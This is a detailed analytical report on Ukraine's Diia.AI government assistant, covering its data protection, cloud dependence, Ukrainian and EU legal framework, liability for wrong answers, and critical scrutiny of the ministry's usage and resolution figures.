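In December 2024, a cyberattack that Ukrainian officials blamed on Russia disabled Ministry of Justice registries, including those for businesses, property, births and marriages. Staff took weeks to restore them all, and some Diia services were unavailable in the meantime. Diia.AI did not yet exist, but its answers about a user's business or property now depend on such records. The gateway would not protect against a similar attack, because it hides data from a language model and does not defend the registries.

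Koval told WIRED Greece that her ministry's security centre monitors the whole Diia system around the clock and stops attacks before they reach it, but she gave no figures. The registries that attackers hit in 2024 belonged to another ministry, so even if the centre stopped every attack on Diia, some of the data behind it could still be at risk.

The state could also let citizens see who looks at their records. 112.ua's *The Diia app will notify who has viewed your data* reports that the government approved a monitoring system for Trembita, the network through which registries exchange data. The ministry plans to tell people in Diia when someone views their information and why, with exceptions connected with crime. If these notices included Diia.AI's look-ups, Olena could check that her question about June had led to only one request, to the tax register. The notices would not cover recordings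 or chat histories, which are not in a registry.

Most outside criticism has concerned Diia as a whole. UNN's *Diia changes form of ownership* reports experts' fears that turning the state enterprise into a joint-stock company could lead to privatisation and trade in the data of 23 million users. The ministry replied that the company would remain entirely state-owned. That addresses privatisation for now, though a later government could change the policy, and it leaves open what the company may do with data under state ownership. According to Koval, Diia has no copies of registry records to sell, but this offers less reassurance about saved chats and any recordings.

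Exodus Privacy, a project that scans Android apps for tracking software, examined a version of the Diia app in February 2025, before the app had an AI assistant. It found code from three trackers. Two were Google tools for crash reports and usage statistics, and the third was Carto, which Exodus listed under location and advertising. The app also requested 43 permissions. Finding the code does not prove that Diia used every function or sent personal data through it. However, Google could receive data through tools like these even if none reached Gemini.

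### What Siaivo could bring home

Siaivo, the Ukrainian model that Diia.AI may later use, would reduce the ministry's dependence on Google. Roman Kyslyi, the chief AI officer, told 24 Канал in June 2026 that data, personal or not, should stay in Ukraine. He said Ukraine would struggle to match the answers of the biggest models from companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. But Ukrainian businesses cannot host those models themselves, and smaller open models are now good enough for most tasks.

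Siaivo starts from Google's Gemma 3. Tsvok told Intelligent CIO Europe that the team had looked at how well each candidate model already handled Ukrainian, and that the main task was to train Gemma further on Ukraine's "unique data". According to the magazine, the project should let government, healthcare, banking and education store and process sensitive data within Ukraine.

According to The Gaze's *Ukraine Develops Independent AI System Using Google Open Framework*, the developers planned to train Siaivo on Google's computers first and move it to local servers later. Training there poses less of a privacy risk than sending citizens' requests to Google, because the training texts come largely from institutions. EconoTimes reported that the ministry said in an October update that developers were digitising material from universities, research institutions and libraries.

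According to Kyivstar's investor release for the third quarter of 2026, cited in the same article, Siaivo had reached a version with 26 billion parameters, or weights. At two bytes each, they would take up 52 gigabytes, which fits in the memory of one high-end AI chip. At 300,000 requests a month, the portal would average about one every nine seconds. The ministry could therefore run Siaivo for the portal on fairly modest hardware, although it would need more for busy periods and much more for the app.

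The project is late. Work began in June 2025, and the Ministry of Digital Transformation of Ukraine still expected a beta release in late spring 2026 when it published *Siaivo*, about a public vote on the model's name. By August, Ferchuk's date for opening the model to users had slipped to January 2027. Even if the team meets that date, Diia.AI may not switch to Siaivo then, because the ministry would first have to repeat its tests of the assistant with a new and probably less capable model.

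The "AI Factory", a planned state computing centre for AI, may also be late. The ministry is working on it with the chipmaker Nvidia and in March expected to open it later in 2026, but in mid-November EconoTimes still described it as a plan. Officials have not said whether Diia.AI would run Siaivo there or on Kyivstar's servers. Requests would stay in Ukraine either way, but on Kyivstar's servers a private company would still handle them.

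If Siaivo ran on the state's own computers, Olena's typed question could stay under state control throughout. The model could receive the real amounts, so its reply could flag 42,500 as wrong. The ministry might still keep the gateway to prevent names from reaching staff or system logs unnecessarily. It could also use Siaivo in the safety filter to check suspicious messages without sending them abroad.

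Ukraine would still depend on foreign suppliers for the original Gemma model and for chips. But a downloaded model keeps working after its maker stops supporting it, whereas the ministry had to replace Gemini 2.0 Flash when Google retired it. Apolitical, citing a European Commission profile, reports that the ministry's AI centre has said that using an outside model raises long-term questions of cost, capacity and sovereignty.

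Moving data back to Ukraine has a serious disadvantage in wartime. In February 2026, the ministry said that moving from local services to Google's cloud had protected government data from Russian missile strikes and from cyberattacks on physical infrastructure. The ministry's statement is hard to reconcile with Kyslyi's view that data should stay in Ukraine. It also seems to conflict with the OECD entry on registry data, but that entry covers only Diia.AI, and the ministry did not name the systems it had moved. One compromise would be to process requests in Ukraine and store encrypted backups abroad, with Ukraine holding the keys.

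The ministry and Kyivstar are developing Siaivo as a language model, which works on text, so it would not solve the problem of recorded speech. A recogniser would still have to transcribe Olena's spoken tax number, and a synthesiser would still have to convert her income to speech. To keep both steps in the country, the ministry would need speech models that it can run itself, either open models or ElevenLabs' models under a licence that allows it.

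Speech recognition looks easier to replace than the synthetic voice. OpenAI's Whisper is free to download and did about as well as ElevenLabs' Scribe v1 in Soniox's Ukrainian test. Commercial models have improved since, and a live service would also need fast results, but the ministry could train an open model further on Ukrainian recordings. A good synthetic voice may be harder to replace because Ukrainian stress and numerals are difficult to get right.

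The ministry could therefore start by running a speech recogniser on its own servers. The ministry cannot control what people say into the microphone, but it can decide which parts of a reply go to ElevenLabs. For example, the voice could tell Olena that her income is on the screen, without saying the amount. That would work for someone who prefers talking to typing, but not for a blind person who needs to hear the amount.

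## What the law requires and who answers for mistakes

Ukraine has no law specifically for AI, so several general laws and a government regulation cover spoken requests to Diia.AI. The main one for recorded speech is Law No. 2297-VI, "On Personal Data Protection", from June 2010, as DLA Piper's *Data Protection in Ukraine* explains. It was still in force when voice requests launched on the portal. The legal publisher Yurinkom Inter had issued the text current as of 7 July 2026, eight days before the launch.

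### What the data law demands of a recording

Article 12 requires an organisation that collects data from someone to tell them at that moment what it is collecting and why, who controls the data, who else will receive it, and what rights they have. The ministry's notice for Diia's education site covers each of these points. A similar notice for voice requests would have to name the companies that receive the audio. The ministry's launch announcement does not name them. The settings page where users agree to voice mode may include such a notice, and it would need to, because consent is valid under this law only if the person knows what they are agreeing to.

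Article 8 lets people ask the ministry whether it processes their data and what the data contain. The ministry has 30 calendar days to answer. Someone who had used voice mode could ask specifically for the audio and the transcript to find out whether anyone keeps recordings.

The same article gives people the right to know how automatic processing works and to be protected from automated decisions that have legal consequences for them. Ordering an income certificate is hardly such a decision, because the certificate only reports what the tax register already contains, but deciding who receives a benefit would be. The article does not specify what the protection involves, whereas the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets people affected by such a decision ask for a human to step in, give their own view and contest the result.

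Article 29 allows transfers of personal data to countries with adequate protection, which include those in the European Economic Area and the parties to the Council of Europe's data protection convention. The United States is in neither group, so if a supplier transcribed Ukrainian voice requests on American servers, the ministry would need another legal basis, such as the speaker's unambiguous consent. The ministry can argue that the gateway removes personal data from typed requests before they leave Diia, but that argument is much weaker for a recording of someone reading out their own address.

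Parliament has been working on a replacement, bill 8153, since October 2022. The ombudsman's office (2025) thinks it meets the standards of the GDPR and the Council of Europe's updated convention. In December 2025 Комітет Верховної Ради України з питань прав людини (2025), parliament's human rights committee, discussed preparing the bill for second reading, and Ukrainianwall.com reported in June 2026 that this work was continuing. Public argument about the bill has centred on cameras rather than government services. The lawyer Tetiana Kozachenko warned that its limits on filming in public could harm journalists and public oversight, while SUD.UA's *No one will be able to approach you with a camera* presents the bill as giving people more control over their data.

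If the final text follows the GDPR closely, the ministry would have to assess the risks before starting any high-risk use of personal data. Whether voice requests count as high-risk would depend on the details, but a national service that sends speech to outside suppliers probably would.

### The legal acts on Diia

The government created the legal basis for the portal in Resolution No. 1137 of December 2019. It later added AI to those rules, probably in June 2025, three months before Diia.AI opened. Decree No. 693 lets portal users get support from both a human and AI, according to 112.ua's *Cabinet allowed the use of artificial intelligence in «Diia»*. UNN's *Identification from 14 years old and AI technologies* reported that Taras Melnychuk, the government's representative in parliament, said the change also covered using AI to provide information and make services easier to receive.

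These rules permit an assistant, but the published summaries mention no accuracy standard or special treatment of speech. The government amended the regulation again on 8 July 2026, a week before voice requests launched, but the timing alone is not evidence that the amendment concerned voice. UCIPR's *Аналіз постанови КМУ “Про внесення зміни до пункту 6 Положення* (2026) describes it as an extension of the portal's functions rather than a new way of providing services.

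The amendment that Melnychuk described also forbids users to enter or collect data on the portal with bots or scripts. Speaking to Diia.AI does not break this rule, since the state provides the agent, but asking a private AI agent to log in and order a certificate probably would. The ban makes the ministry the only provider of agents on its portal, which is good for security but leaves people with no alternative agent there if they find Diia.AI unreliable.

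Another law, on providing electronic public services, closely fits the income certificate. It allows for an "automatic mode", in which software provides a service without further work by an official. It also stops agencies from demanding documents the state already holds in its systems, and gives electronic results the same status as paper ones. The ministry sets out the current text beside its proposed amendments in *Порівняльна таблиця* (2026) ("Comparison table").

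The law defines an electronic service as one that people request in electronic form or that the state provides without a request. It does not mention speech. The most natural reading is that spoken words become an electronic request once software has turned them into text and selected a service. The transcript would then be important in a dispute, because it could be the only record of what the user asked for.

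### Notice, reasons and appeal

Ukraine's law on administrative procedure sets general standards for how public bodies treat people, including impartiality, a reasonable time limit, the right to take part in one's own case and an effective remedy. Officials designed these standards for cases that a person handles using a file. The ministry's draft amendments are meant to adapt them to services that software provides within seconds.

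Under the draft, the system would tell people when it has accepted their request, what stage the request has reached, what is missing or inconsistent, what the decision is and how to appeal. An agency whose decision harms someone's rights or interests would have to give reasons. If the state offered someone a service they hadn't requested, it would have to tell them what event prompted the offer and get their agreement. This rule would suit the ministry's plans for an assistant that suggests benefits without being asked.

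The ministry's draft is weaker on automatic services. The person would have a right to take part only when the software finds an error or a gap, and the software checks arithmetic, format and logical consistency. A request for the wrong three months would pass these checks, so the user would get no warning under the draft. A duty to confirm spoken requests before acting on them would solve most of this problem.

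### Rules for AI that are still voluntary

The ministry (Мінцифра) plans to regulate AI in two stages. Its draft *Стратегія розвитку штучного інтелекту в Україні на період до 2030 року* ("Strategy for the development of AI in Ukraine until 2030") relies on voluntary codes, standards, test programmes and purchasing requirements from 2026 to 2028. An AI law and a single digital regulator would follow between 2028 and 2030. The ministry consulted the public on the draft from 15 to 30 June 2026, according to its consultation report. The published text still has blanks for the date and number of the government's approval.

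The draft accepts AI agents in public services on condition that they preserve human control, responsibility, transparency, non-discrimination, cybersecurity and data protection. Its transparency target is that at least 70% of public-sector AI systems should come with information about how they work by 2028, and all of them by 2030. Nobody has a baseline figure. On this timetable, Diia.AI could operate for more than four years after its launch before the target required it to provide this information.

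In the meantime, the ministry's *Delegate the routine to AI* (2026) introduces a handbook for people who use assistants and agents at work. Its central principle is that a human always remains responsible for the outcome. This is easy to apply when a civil servant asks a chatbot to draft a letter, but much harder in an automatic service, where no official sees the individual request. The responsible human would have to be whoever approved the service, which in practice means the institution.

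The ministry owns Diia.AI, makes national AI policy and would coordinate the voluntary stage, so it is in effect supervising its own assistant until Ukraine has an independent supervisory body. The draft strategy says Ukraine needs such a body, with its own budget and experts, and that it must meet EU standards of independence.

### Does the law forbid cloud AI?

Ukraine's Ministry of Economy runs ePermit, a service on the Diia portal for business permits and licences that uses AI to check applications for veterinary licences. Google DeepMind's *The Ministry of Economy, Ecology and Agriculture of Ukraine digitizes licensing process* states that all AI in Ukrainian public services must run in "closed infrastructure, with no external API calls or cloud dependencies". An API call is a request from one program to another. Diia.AI runs on Google's cloud, and its software makes an API call when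 it sends a question to Gemini. If the statement is correct, Google is supplying a service that breaks this rule.

The case study's claim about what the law requires of every public service is probably too broad. Google DeepMind does not name the law, and the official it quotes makes a narrower claim. Oleksandr Tsybort, the deputy minister responsible, said "we" must meet strict legal and security requirements and keep all operations in a closed environment. He may have meant only ePermit, and Google DeepMind may have extended his remark to all public services.

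The two systems also handle different material. On ePermit, one model reads scanned documents and a second, Google's Gemma 3, compares them with registry data, checks conditions such as the applicant's age and education, and recommends that an official issue the licence, reject the application or examine it further. The models need names, dates and identity numbers to do this, so the developers could not hide them. Both models run on hardware in a Ukrainian data centre. Diia.AI combines Google's cloud with the government's own systems, according to Digital State UA's *Ukraine Just Launched the World’s First National AI Assistant for Government Services*. Its gateway is meant to hide such details from Gemini. A security rule for personal or official records could therefore apply to ePermit but not to what Diia.AI sends to Google.

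Ukraine has laws on the security of state information systems, but it also allows some use of the cloud. Parliament passed a law on cloud services in February 2022. The following month, after the full-scale invasion, the government allowed public bodies to place state information in clouds and data centres abroad while martial law lasts. Neither measure was written for AI assistants. They suggest that there is no total ban on placing state information in the cloud, but they are weaker evidence of a specific exemption for such assistants.

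The ministry's plans also suggest that the law does not ban foreign cloud infrastructure. The draft strategy lists dependence on it as a threat, which would be odd if using it were already illegal. The strategy's target is for 15% of state bodies to have access to Ukrainian-controlled AI infrastructure by 2028 and all of them by 2030. If the law already required such infrastructure, most state bodies would have to wait years to use AI at all. When Roman Kyslyi told 24 Канал that data should stay in Ukraine, he was likewise describing policy rather than a legal requirement.

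There is no known published rule that matches Google DeepMind's sentence, and no known exemption for Diia.AI. The most likely explanation is that the case study took a requirement for systems that process protected information and presented it as a rule for all public AI. This would still leave the question open for voice requests. If an outside supplier receives the original recording, Diia.AI is handling personal data that has not been hidden, much as ePermit does, and Tsybort's stricter standard becomes relevant again.

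### What European rules would add

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation that Ukraine belongs to, adopted a convention on AI in May 2024 that applies to public authorities and companies acting for them. Where an AI system could significantly affect human rights, people must be able to get enough information to contest a decision and have an effective way to complain. Governments must also seek to ensure, as the context requires, that people know when they are dealing with a machine.

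The draft strategy lists the convention among the international frameworks that Ukraine has adopted, which does not necessarily make it binding. A signature signals support, but a treaty binds a country only after the country has ratified it and the treaty has entered into force. The strategy gives no date for either step. Some Ukrainian public institutions already use HUDERIA, the Council of Europe's method for assessing AI's effects on human rights. The assessment is voluntary, and the ministry has not published one for Diia.AI.

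The EU's AI Act is more detailed. Article 50 requires providers to design systems that talk to people so that users know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. Under the version of the Act adopted in 2024, this duty began to apply on 2 August 2026, about two weeks after Diia.AI added voice requests. Diia.AI would have little trouble complying, because its name contains "AI" and users press a button in its chat to start talking. The duty matters more on a telephone hotline, where callers may expect an official and hear a natural voice.

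Article 50 also requires providers of synthetic audio to mark it so that other software can detect it. For Diia.AI, this duty would fall mainly on the supplier of the voice. The mark could help people expose a fake recording of "Diia" asking for bank details, but only if they had a tool to detect the mark and the fraudster had used a system that adds one.

The Act sets stricter rules for high-risk systems, including those that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for essential benefits. The income certificate does not fit this description, but a future agent that worked out which families qualified for help might. The Act would then require human oversight, records and risk management. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these rules from August 2026 to as late as December 2027, but left the duty to disclose AI unchanged.

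Millions of Ukrainians live in EU countries, and many still need documents from home. The Act covers providers and deployers outside the EU when people use the system's output inside it. On a literal reading, that covers Diia.AI when a Ukrainian in Warsaw listens to its answer. The Act's limited exception for foreign public authorities engaged in police and judicial cooperation supports this reading, because it would be unnecessary if foreign authorities were outside the Act's scope. However, the preamble refers to output that is "intended" for use in the EU, and the ministry could argue that it built Diia.AI for people dealing with Ukraine, wherever they are.

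The literal reading seems better, since the ministry knows that Ukrainians abroad use Diia. But it would have few practical consequences. A Polish regulator could hardly fine a Ukrainian ministry without causing a diplomatic dispute, and Diia.AI already seems to meet the duty most likely to apply, which is disclosure.

Ukraine's bid to join the EU will probably have more effect. As a candidate, Ukraine has to bring its laws into line with the EU's. The draft strategy schedules full alignment with the AI Act for 2027 to 2030 in one passage and for 2028 to 2030 in another. One obstacle it identifies is that Ukraine has not adopted the technical standards needed to certify high-risk systems.

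### When wrong advice leads to a missed deadline

Suppose a sole trader who pays tax every quarter asks Diia.AI aloud when her next return is due. It is due 40 days after the quarter ends, but the assistant says 60 days, the deadline for traders who file once a year. She files two weeks late, and the tax service fines her 340 hryvnias.

Her first problem is that the fine is lawful. Ukraine's Tax Code protects taxpayers who followed a written individual consultation from the tax service, but an answer from another ministry's chatbot doesn't count as one. She can ask the tax service to cancel the fine and show it the chat, though it doesn't have to accept Diia.AI's mistake as an excuse.

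She could then claim the money from the ministry. Ukraine's constitution and Civil Code make the state pay for harm that public bodies cause through unlawful decisions, actions or inaction, even if no official was at fault. She would have to show that the answer was an unlawful action and that it caused the delay. The ministry could reply that the assistant gives general information, that tax deadlines are public, and that she should have checked.

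A disclaimer would strengthen that reply. *Information on the Use of Artificial Intelligence*, on Uzbekistan's state portal, tells users that AI answers are advisory and may be inaccurate or out of date. Such a warning is honest, but it is hard to reconcile with an invitation to rely on the assistant instead of searching for the rules. In a similar conflict in 2024, a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom the airline's chatbot had misinformed about refunds. The airline had argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The tribunal held that the company was responsible for everything on its website, and saw no reason why the passenger should have checked one part of it against another.

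That ruling has no force in Ukraine, but its reasoning applies even more strongly to a government portal, because people have more reason to trust official advice and no competing provider to consult. The trader therefore ought to win. But few people would go to court over 340 hryvnias, so the ministry would do more good by setting up a simple way to report costly errors and confirm them to the tax service.

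Asking by voice could also weaken her evidence. The written reply stays in the chat history and would prove that the assistant said 60 days. But if the history did not include her spoken question, the ministry could suggest that she had asked about annual returns. Anyone who plans to rely on a spoken answer about a deadline should type the question again and save the reply.

### When the agent orders the wrong document

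A wrong document is usually easier to put right, because the user can order another. The user has few other legal remedies. If a certificate covers the wrong months, its figures are still correct, so the right to have inaccurate data corrected does not help, and there is no refusal to appeal.

If a bank rejected a loan application over a certificate the assistant got wrong, a court would probably consider the lost loan too remote from the assistant's mistake, since the user could have read the document before sending it. A driver who mistakenly accepted someone else's traffic fine in the mobile app would have made a statement with legal effects, and would need to challenge it quickly, before the appeal deadline.

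Responsibility also depends on which part of the service failed. The table applies the general rules to the most likely cases. No Ukrainian court is known to have ruled on how those rules apply to Diia.AI.

| What went wrong | Who should answer to the user | First step |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant gave wrong advice | The ministry, as owner of the portal | Complain in writing and attach the chat |
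| The certificate covers the wrong months | The ministry, if the user's request was clear | Order a new certificate |
| The income figures are wrong | The tax service, which holds the register | Ask it to correct the record |
| Someone misused a recording | The ministry, as data controller | Complain to the ombudsman or go to court |

The table omits Google, ElevenLabs and Kitsoft because users have no contract with them for this service. The ministry may be able to recover money from a supplier, depending on contracts that it has not published. The EU's new Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and applies to products sold from 9 December 2026. The ministry's June 2025 advice to developers has a section on it. The directive would not help the trader even if Ukraine adopted it, because it covers injury, damaged property and lost data, but not fines.

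### Complaints and human help

Terms of use for Diia.AI, where users would expect to learn who is responsible, are hard to find. The 2025 agreement for organisations connecting to the portal names the ministry as the portal's owner. Users therefore have good grounds to complain to the ministry, even if staff at the state enterprise that administers the portal caused the fault.

Users can complain about a reply by submitting a written appeal, which they can do electronically. Ukraine's law on citizens' appeals normally gives a public body one month to respond. Pressing dislike under a reply does not count as a complaint, since nobody has to answer it. A complaint that only reports a bad answer is easy to close with an apology, so it helps to state what the user asked, what the assistant replied and what the user wants the ministry to do.

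The user can also ask for a person. The government's decree provides for both human and AI support on the portal, but the summaries of it do not mention a right to switch between them at any point or a time limit for a human reply. The 85% in hi-tech.ua's *Artificial intelligence handles 85% of support requests Action* ("Action" is a literal translation of "Diia") is the share of requests that now go to a machine first. A user who has just received a wrong answer from one AI system needs a visible way to bypass the next one and reach a person.

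Privacy complaints go to the parliamentary ombudsman. According to ZMINA's *Ukraine to establish new personal data protection agency*, these complaints rose sharply in 2024 and 2025, and in 2025 the ombudsman initiated 35 criminal proceedings over privacy violations. Most of the violations involved collecting confidential information without consent. A second bill, No. 6177, would create an independent commission for personal data. The commission would probably help Diia.AI users more than another set of principles, because a specialised regulator could inspect contracts and servers that individual complainants never see.

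## How much it is used and how well it works

The ministry has published figures for Diia.AI since the day after the service opened, but apparently none for spoken requests. All the figures come from officials, either directly or through news reports, and nobody outside the ministry seems to have audited them.

### The published figures

The most detailed count covers a single day. Fedorov reported 4,364 users, 6,366 conversations and 425 income certificates on 1 September 2025, according to dev.ua's *Let's make Ukraine an AI-friendly state*. Later announcements give fewer figures. The Ministry of Digital Transformation's *A year of AI-driven transformation* (2026) gives only the number of users. When the app version opened, Borniakov gave the numbers of users and messages but not the number of certificates, according to glavnoe.in.ua's *Ukraine launches Diia.AI, the world's first national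 AI agent for public services* (2026).

| Where | Period | People | Messages | Income certificates | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Portal | 1 September 2025 | 4,364 | 19,344 | 425 | dev.ua |
| Portal | First two weeks | 20,000 | 64,000 | – | Ministry of Digital Transformation of Ukraine |
| Portal | To late September 2025 | Over 35,000 | – | Over 1,000 | Digital State UA |
| Portal | To early February 2026 | Over 200,000 | – | – | Ministry of Digital Transformation |
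| Portal | To March 2026 | Over 200,000 | – | Over 6,000 | RBC-Ukraine |
| Portal | To mid-May 2026 | Over 350,000 | About 2 million | – | glavnoe.in.ua |
| Portal | To June 2026 | Over 350,000 | 2 million | – | EconoTimes |
| App | First 24 hours, from 14 May 2026 | 100,000 | – | – | РБК-Україна |
| App | First week | Over 1 million | – | – | Kyiv Independent |
| App | First two weeks | Almost 2 million | – | – | РБК-Україна |
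| App | First month | 3 million | – | – | EconoTimes |

On the first day, the portal assistant issued almost ten certificates for every hundred users. By late September the overall figure had fallen to about three per hundred, and in March it was still about three. These figures don't show how often requests succeeded, because many people came to ask a question or try out the chat. Three certificates per hundred users would be a good result if only four wanted one but a terrible result if thirty did, and the ministry has not said how many people asked for one.

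Most people who need an income certificate probably still order it from the ordinary menu rather than through the chat. On launch day, the assistant issued 425 certificates, 23% of that day's total, which implies a total of about 1,850. Between late September and March, it issued about 5,000 more, or roughly 32 a day. If the daily total stayed at 1,850, the chat's share fell to less than 2%. The tax service's figures for early 2025 work out at about 3,600 applicants a day on the portal, which would make the share even smaller. In March 2026, the ministry was still quoting the launch-day share, rounded up to a quarter.

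Users sent an average of 4.4 messages each on the first day, 3.2 over the first two weeks and 5.7 by mid-May. The later increase could mean that people came back with new questions or had to rephrase old ones. The averages also include attempts to break the assistant, unless the ministry removed them.

Two million messages in eight and a half months is an average of about 240,000 a month, more than the team had planned for but below the 300,000 that Ovcharenko expected soon after the launch. By May the assistant had reached about 5% of the portal's 7 million users. The June figures match those Borniakov gave in mid-May, so the ministry probably repeated them without a new count.

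### Three million people in the app

EconoTimes reported that 3 million citizens used the app's agent "to generate records and pay fines" in its first month. Taken literally, this means 3 million people completed a service. The article attributes the number to the ministry but does not identify the statement it came from.

The 3 million most likely includes everyone who used the agent in any way, since it fits with Koval's earlier, loosely worded counts. It may even include drivers who only opened a notice of a fine. Koval told РБК-Україна that 100,000 people had "used" the new assistant in its first 24 hours and almost 2 million in two weeks. In her op-ed for the Kyiv Independent, she wrote that the same 100,000 had "tested" it. She gave no number of certificates issued or fines paid.

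The literal reading is also implausible because the app has 24 million users, so one in eight would have had to get a residence certificate or pay a traffic fine through a new chat within a month. If app users completed services at the rate portal users ordered certificates, 3 million people would have completed about 90,000 services. The true number could be several times higher, because people who get a fine notice already have something to pay, but it would still be far below 3 million.

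About a million people tried the agent in each of the first two weeks, and another million in the rest of the month. Some slowdown is normal after people who were only curious have tried it. The ministry would need to publish how many people came back in the second or third month to show whether they kept using the agent.

### The report of 350,000 certificates

The day after the app launch, dev.ua reported that Borniakov had told a conference that the portal's assistant had issued more than 350,000 certificates and received more than 6 million requests. A day earlier, at the ministry's own summit, he had put the number of users at 350,000 and the number of messages at about 2 million.

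The figure of 350,000 certificates by mid-May is almost certainly a mistake. The total in March was just over 6,000. To reach 350,000, the assistant would have had to issue more than 4,500 a day, about 140 times its earlier rate and more than the whole portal handled in early 2025. Either Borniakov or the reporter probably gave the number of users as the number of certificates.

The figure of 6 million requests is harder to explain. If the ministry's 2 million excludes messages blocked by the safety filter, the other 4 million could be off-topic requests and attacks, which Borniakov has complained are constant. The larger figure could also include requests between programs inside the system, since one user message can trigger several. Or it may be another mistake, confusing requests with the roughly 6 million people who use the portal each year. Unless the ministry explains the difference,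 2 million is the better figure because officials gave it both at the summit and in the June update.

### What "resolved" means

Officials have said that AI resolves 85%, more than 90% and, most recently, more than 95% of requests. At least the first two figures are for the AI consultant that answers people who write to Diia's support team, not Diia.AI. The consultant opened in June 2025, is based on ChatGPT and works in Telegram, Viber and Facebook Messenger, according to Babel's *More than half of the requests in "Diia" are already processed*. It runs on Microsoft's Azure cloud, UNN reports, whereas Diia.AI uses Gemini on Google's cloud. The ministry's February 2026 review lists the two products separately.

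| Date | Share resolved | Product | What officials have said about the measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2025 | 52% | Support consultant | Closed without an operator, after a chatbot had dealt with most requests |
| By September 2025 | 85% | Support consultant | "Independently processed" |
| February 2026 | Over 90% | Support consultant | "Resolves", with no definition |
| August 2026 | Over 95% | "Diia's AI assistant", probably the support consultant | No method given |

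The 52% figure is the only one with enough detail to check. According to dev.ua's *27,800 requests were closed by AI without operator participation*, the support team received 251,627 requests. A chatbot closed 198,164 of them, and the other 53,463 went to the AI consultant and human operators. The consultant closed 27,800 of these, or 52%, without an operator.

In the same data, the consultant alone closed 11% of all 251,627 requests, and the chatbot and consultant together closed 90%. An official could therefore have announced "90% without an operator" in the consultant's first summer, without any improvement in its answers. The ministry has not said whether its later percentages are shares of all requests or only of those that reach the consultant.

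The consultant probably did improve somewhat, too. When Fedorov announced the 85%, he said it had conducted over half a million dialogues and handled more than 350,000 on its own, according to dev.ua. That is about 70%, which is compatible with the 85% if 70% is the average since June and 85% was the latest rate. The consultant also went from covering about 45 services in 2025 to more than 165 by February 2026, which reduced the need to pass people on.

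A request can be closed without an operator even if the user's problem remains unsolved. Suppose 100 people write to support. Ten reach an operator, 60 confirm that the consultant solved their problem, and 30 leave without replying. The consultant has closed 90% of the requests, but only 60% of the users have confirmed that it helped. UNN reports that the consultant asks users at the end whether it has resolved their question, so the ministry could publish the share who say yes.

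According to the abstract of a talk by Korovin, the product manager at the ministry's AI centre, the team automated 90% of support requests without a drop in customer satisfaction. Satisfaction would probably have fallen if many people had given up in frustration, although people who leave early are also less likely to give a rating. The clearest benefit is in waiting times. Fedorov said that the share of cases in which every operator was busy fell from 5–7% to less than 0.01%, a figure that doesn't depend on how "resolved" is defined.

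Some reports apply the consultant's results to Diia.AI. Komersant Ukrainian's *Ukraine launches state AI on Google Gemini* (2025) claims that Diia.AI closes about 85% of citizens' requests. The same article gives the number of services it advises on as more than 200 in one place and more than 150 in another, which suggests that the writer combined figures for two products. The 95% figure comes from the Ministry of Digital Transformation's *One correct prompt instead of hours of routine work* (2026), an announcement of a course for civil servants, and continues the support team's series of figures. It is weak evidence about Diia.AI and even weaker evidence about its voice mode.

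Apolitical's case study reports a satisfaction score above 80% from Diia.AI's initial rollout, but doesn't give the number of people who answered or the question they were asked. It also projects that Diia.AI will save citizens more than a million hours a year. At the portal's rate of about 240,000 messages a month, messages would have to save an average of about 20 minutes each, and some are only greetings or attempted attacks. The projection is plausible only if use grows a great deal, as it may have done in the app.

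### Voice since July 2026

Nobody seems to have published an independent test of Diia.AI with either typed or spoken requests, and it is unknown how much people use the voice mode. The ministry's launch announcement included no target for voice use. Four weeks later, Kyslyi promoted the feature in РБК-Україна without saying how many people had tried it. EconoTimes's coverage of the ministry's October update gives no usage figures either.

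The ministry should already have enough spoken requests to measure. The portal receives 240,000 messages a month, so if one in twenty were spoken, there would be 12,000 spoken requests a month. The ministry can presumably also count how many people turned on voice mode and how many used it more than once.

### Was it the world's first?

Claims that Diia.AI is the first of its kind have varied. At the September 2025 portal launch, Fedorov called it the first AI assistant to deliver government services "directly in a chat interface", according to the President of Ukraine. Digital State UA shortened this to the "world's first national AI assistant". In May 2026, glavnoe.in.ua reported Borniakov as saying that Diia.AI *would become* the first national AI agent for public services.

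Estonia, Singapore and Britain had AI assistants in the public sector before Diia.AI, as razomua.media's *The State Learned to Listen* points out. The ministry says Diia.AI differs because it completes a service in the chat, while others give advice. Some foreign systems that officials mention do not compete with Diia.AI, because they help government staff with their own work. Kyslyi's examples of these include Singapore's Pair Chat, which about 80% of the country's 150,000 civil servants use, and Japan's Gennai, which is being extended to about 180,000 government staff.

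The ministry's claim to be first is harder to defend against Albania, whose assistant, Diella, opened on the state portal e-Albania in January 2025, eight months before Diia.AI. By September, when the Albanian prime minister gave Diella the title of minister, it had helped to issue 36,600 documents, according to official figures. Diia.AI had issued just over 1,000 by the end of that month. Albania was first even under the ministry's narrower definition if Albanians completed their orders in conversation with Diella, but not if Diella only guided them to the right form.

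Sources also disagree about who awarded the record. Kitsoft credits Guinness World Records, while Apolitical says the "World Record Book" recognised the assistant at a summit in Kyiv in November 2025. That name may be a loose translation of the Ukrainian name for Guinness, or it may refer to a different organisation. An entry published by Guinness would settle the question, but the entry in the OECD's catalogue can't, because Ukraine's own contact point submitted it.

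In the same month, Diia.AI won an award for services to citizens at the European Commission's SEMIC conference in Copenhagen, according to Apolitical. The award suggests that specialists outside Ukraine thought well of the project. But neither the award nor a record for being first measures how often the assistant answers correctly.

### How to test it properly

A proper test would measure how often people get the right answer or document, and whether they would have done as well with the ordinary menu.

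The test sample should reflect what people ask. Twenty services account for 70% of requests in Diia, according to the Ministry of Digital Transformation of Ukraine, so in a test of 400 questions, 280 could cover those services and 120 the rest. If Diia.AI got 90% of the 400 right, the margin of error would be about three percentage points either way. Testers should report results for unusual cases separately so that the average doesn't hide them.

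Two specialists would write the correct answer to each question based on current law, without seeing Diia.AI's reply, and a third would settle disagreements. Markers would then classify each reply as complete, incomplete, wrong or a refusal, without knowing whether the question was typed or spoken.

Asking each question in five new chats would show how consistent the answers are. If each answer had a 95% chance of being right, independently of the others, all five would be right for only about 77% of questions (0.95⁵). But mistakes would probably cluster on difficult questions, which would raise that share. The developers could then investigate the questions that got at least one wrong answer.

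Document requests need a different test, because ordering a document requires a real account. Testers could give volunteers a task such as "Your bank wants proof of your income for the last six months", assign them at random to the menu, the typed chat or voice, and count how many in each group get the correct certificate within ten minutes. Random assignment matters because people who choose to speak may be older, or less used to websites, than people who choose the menu.

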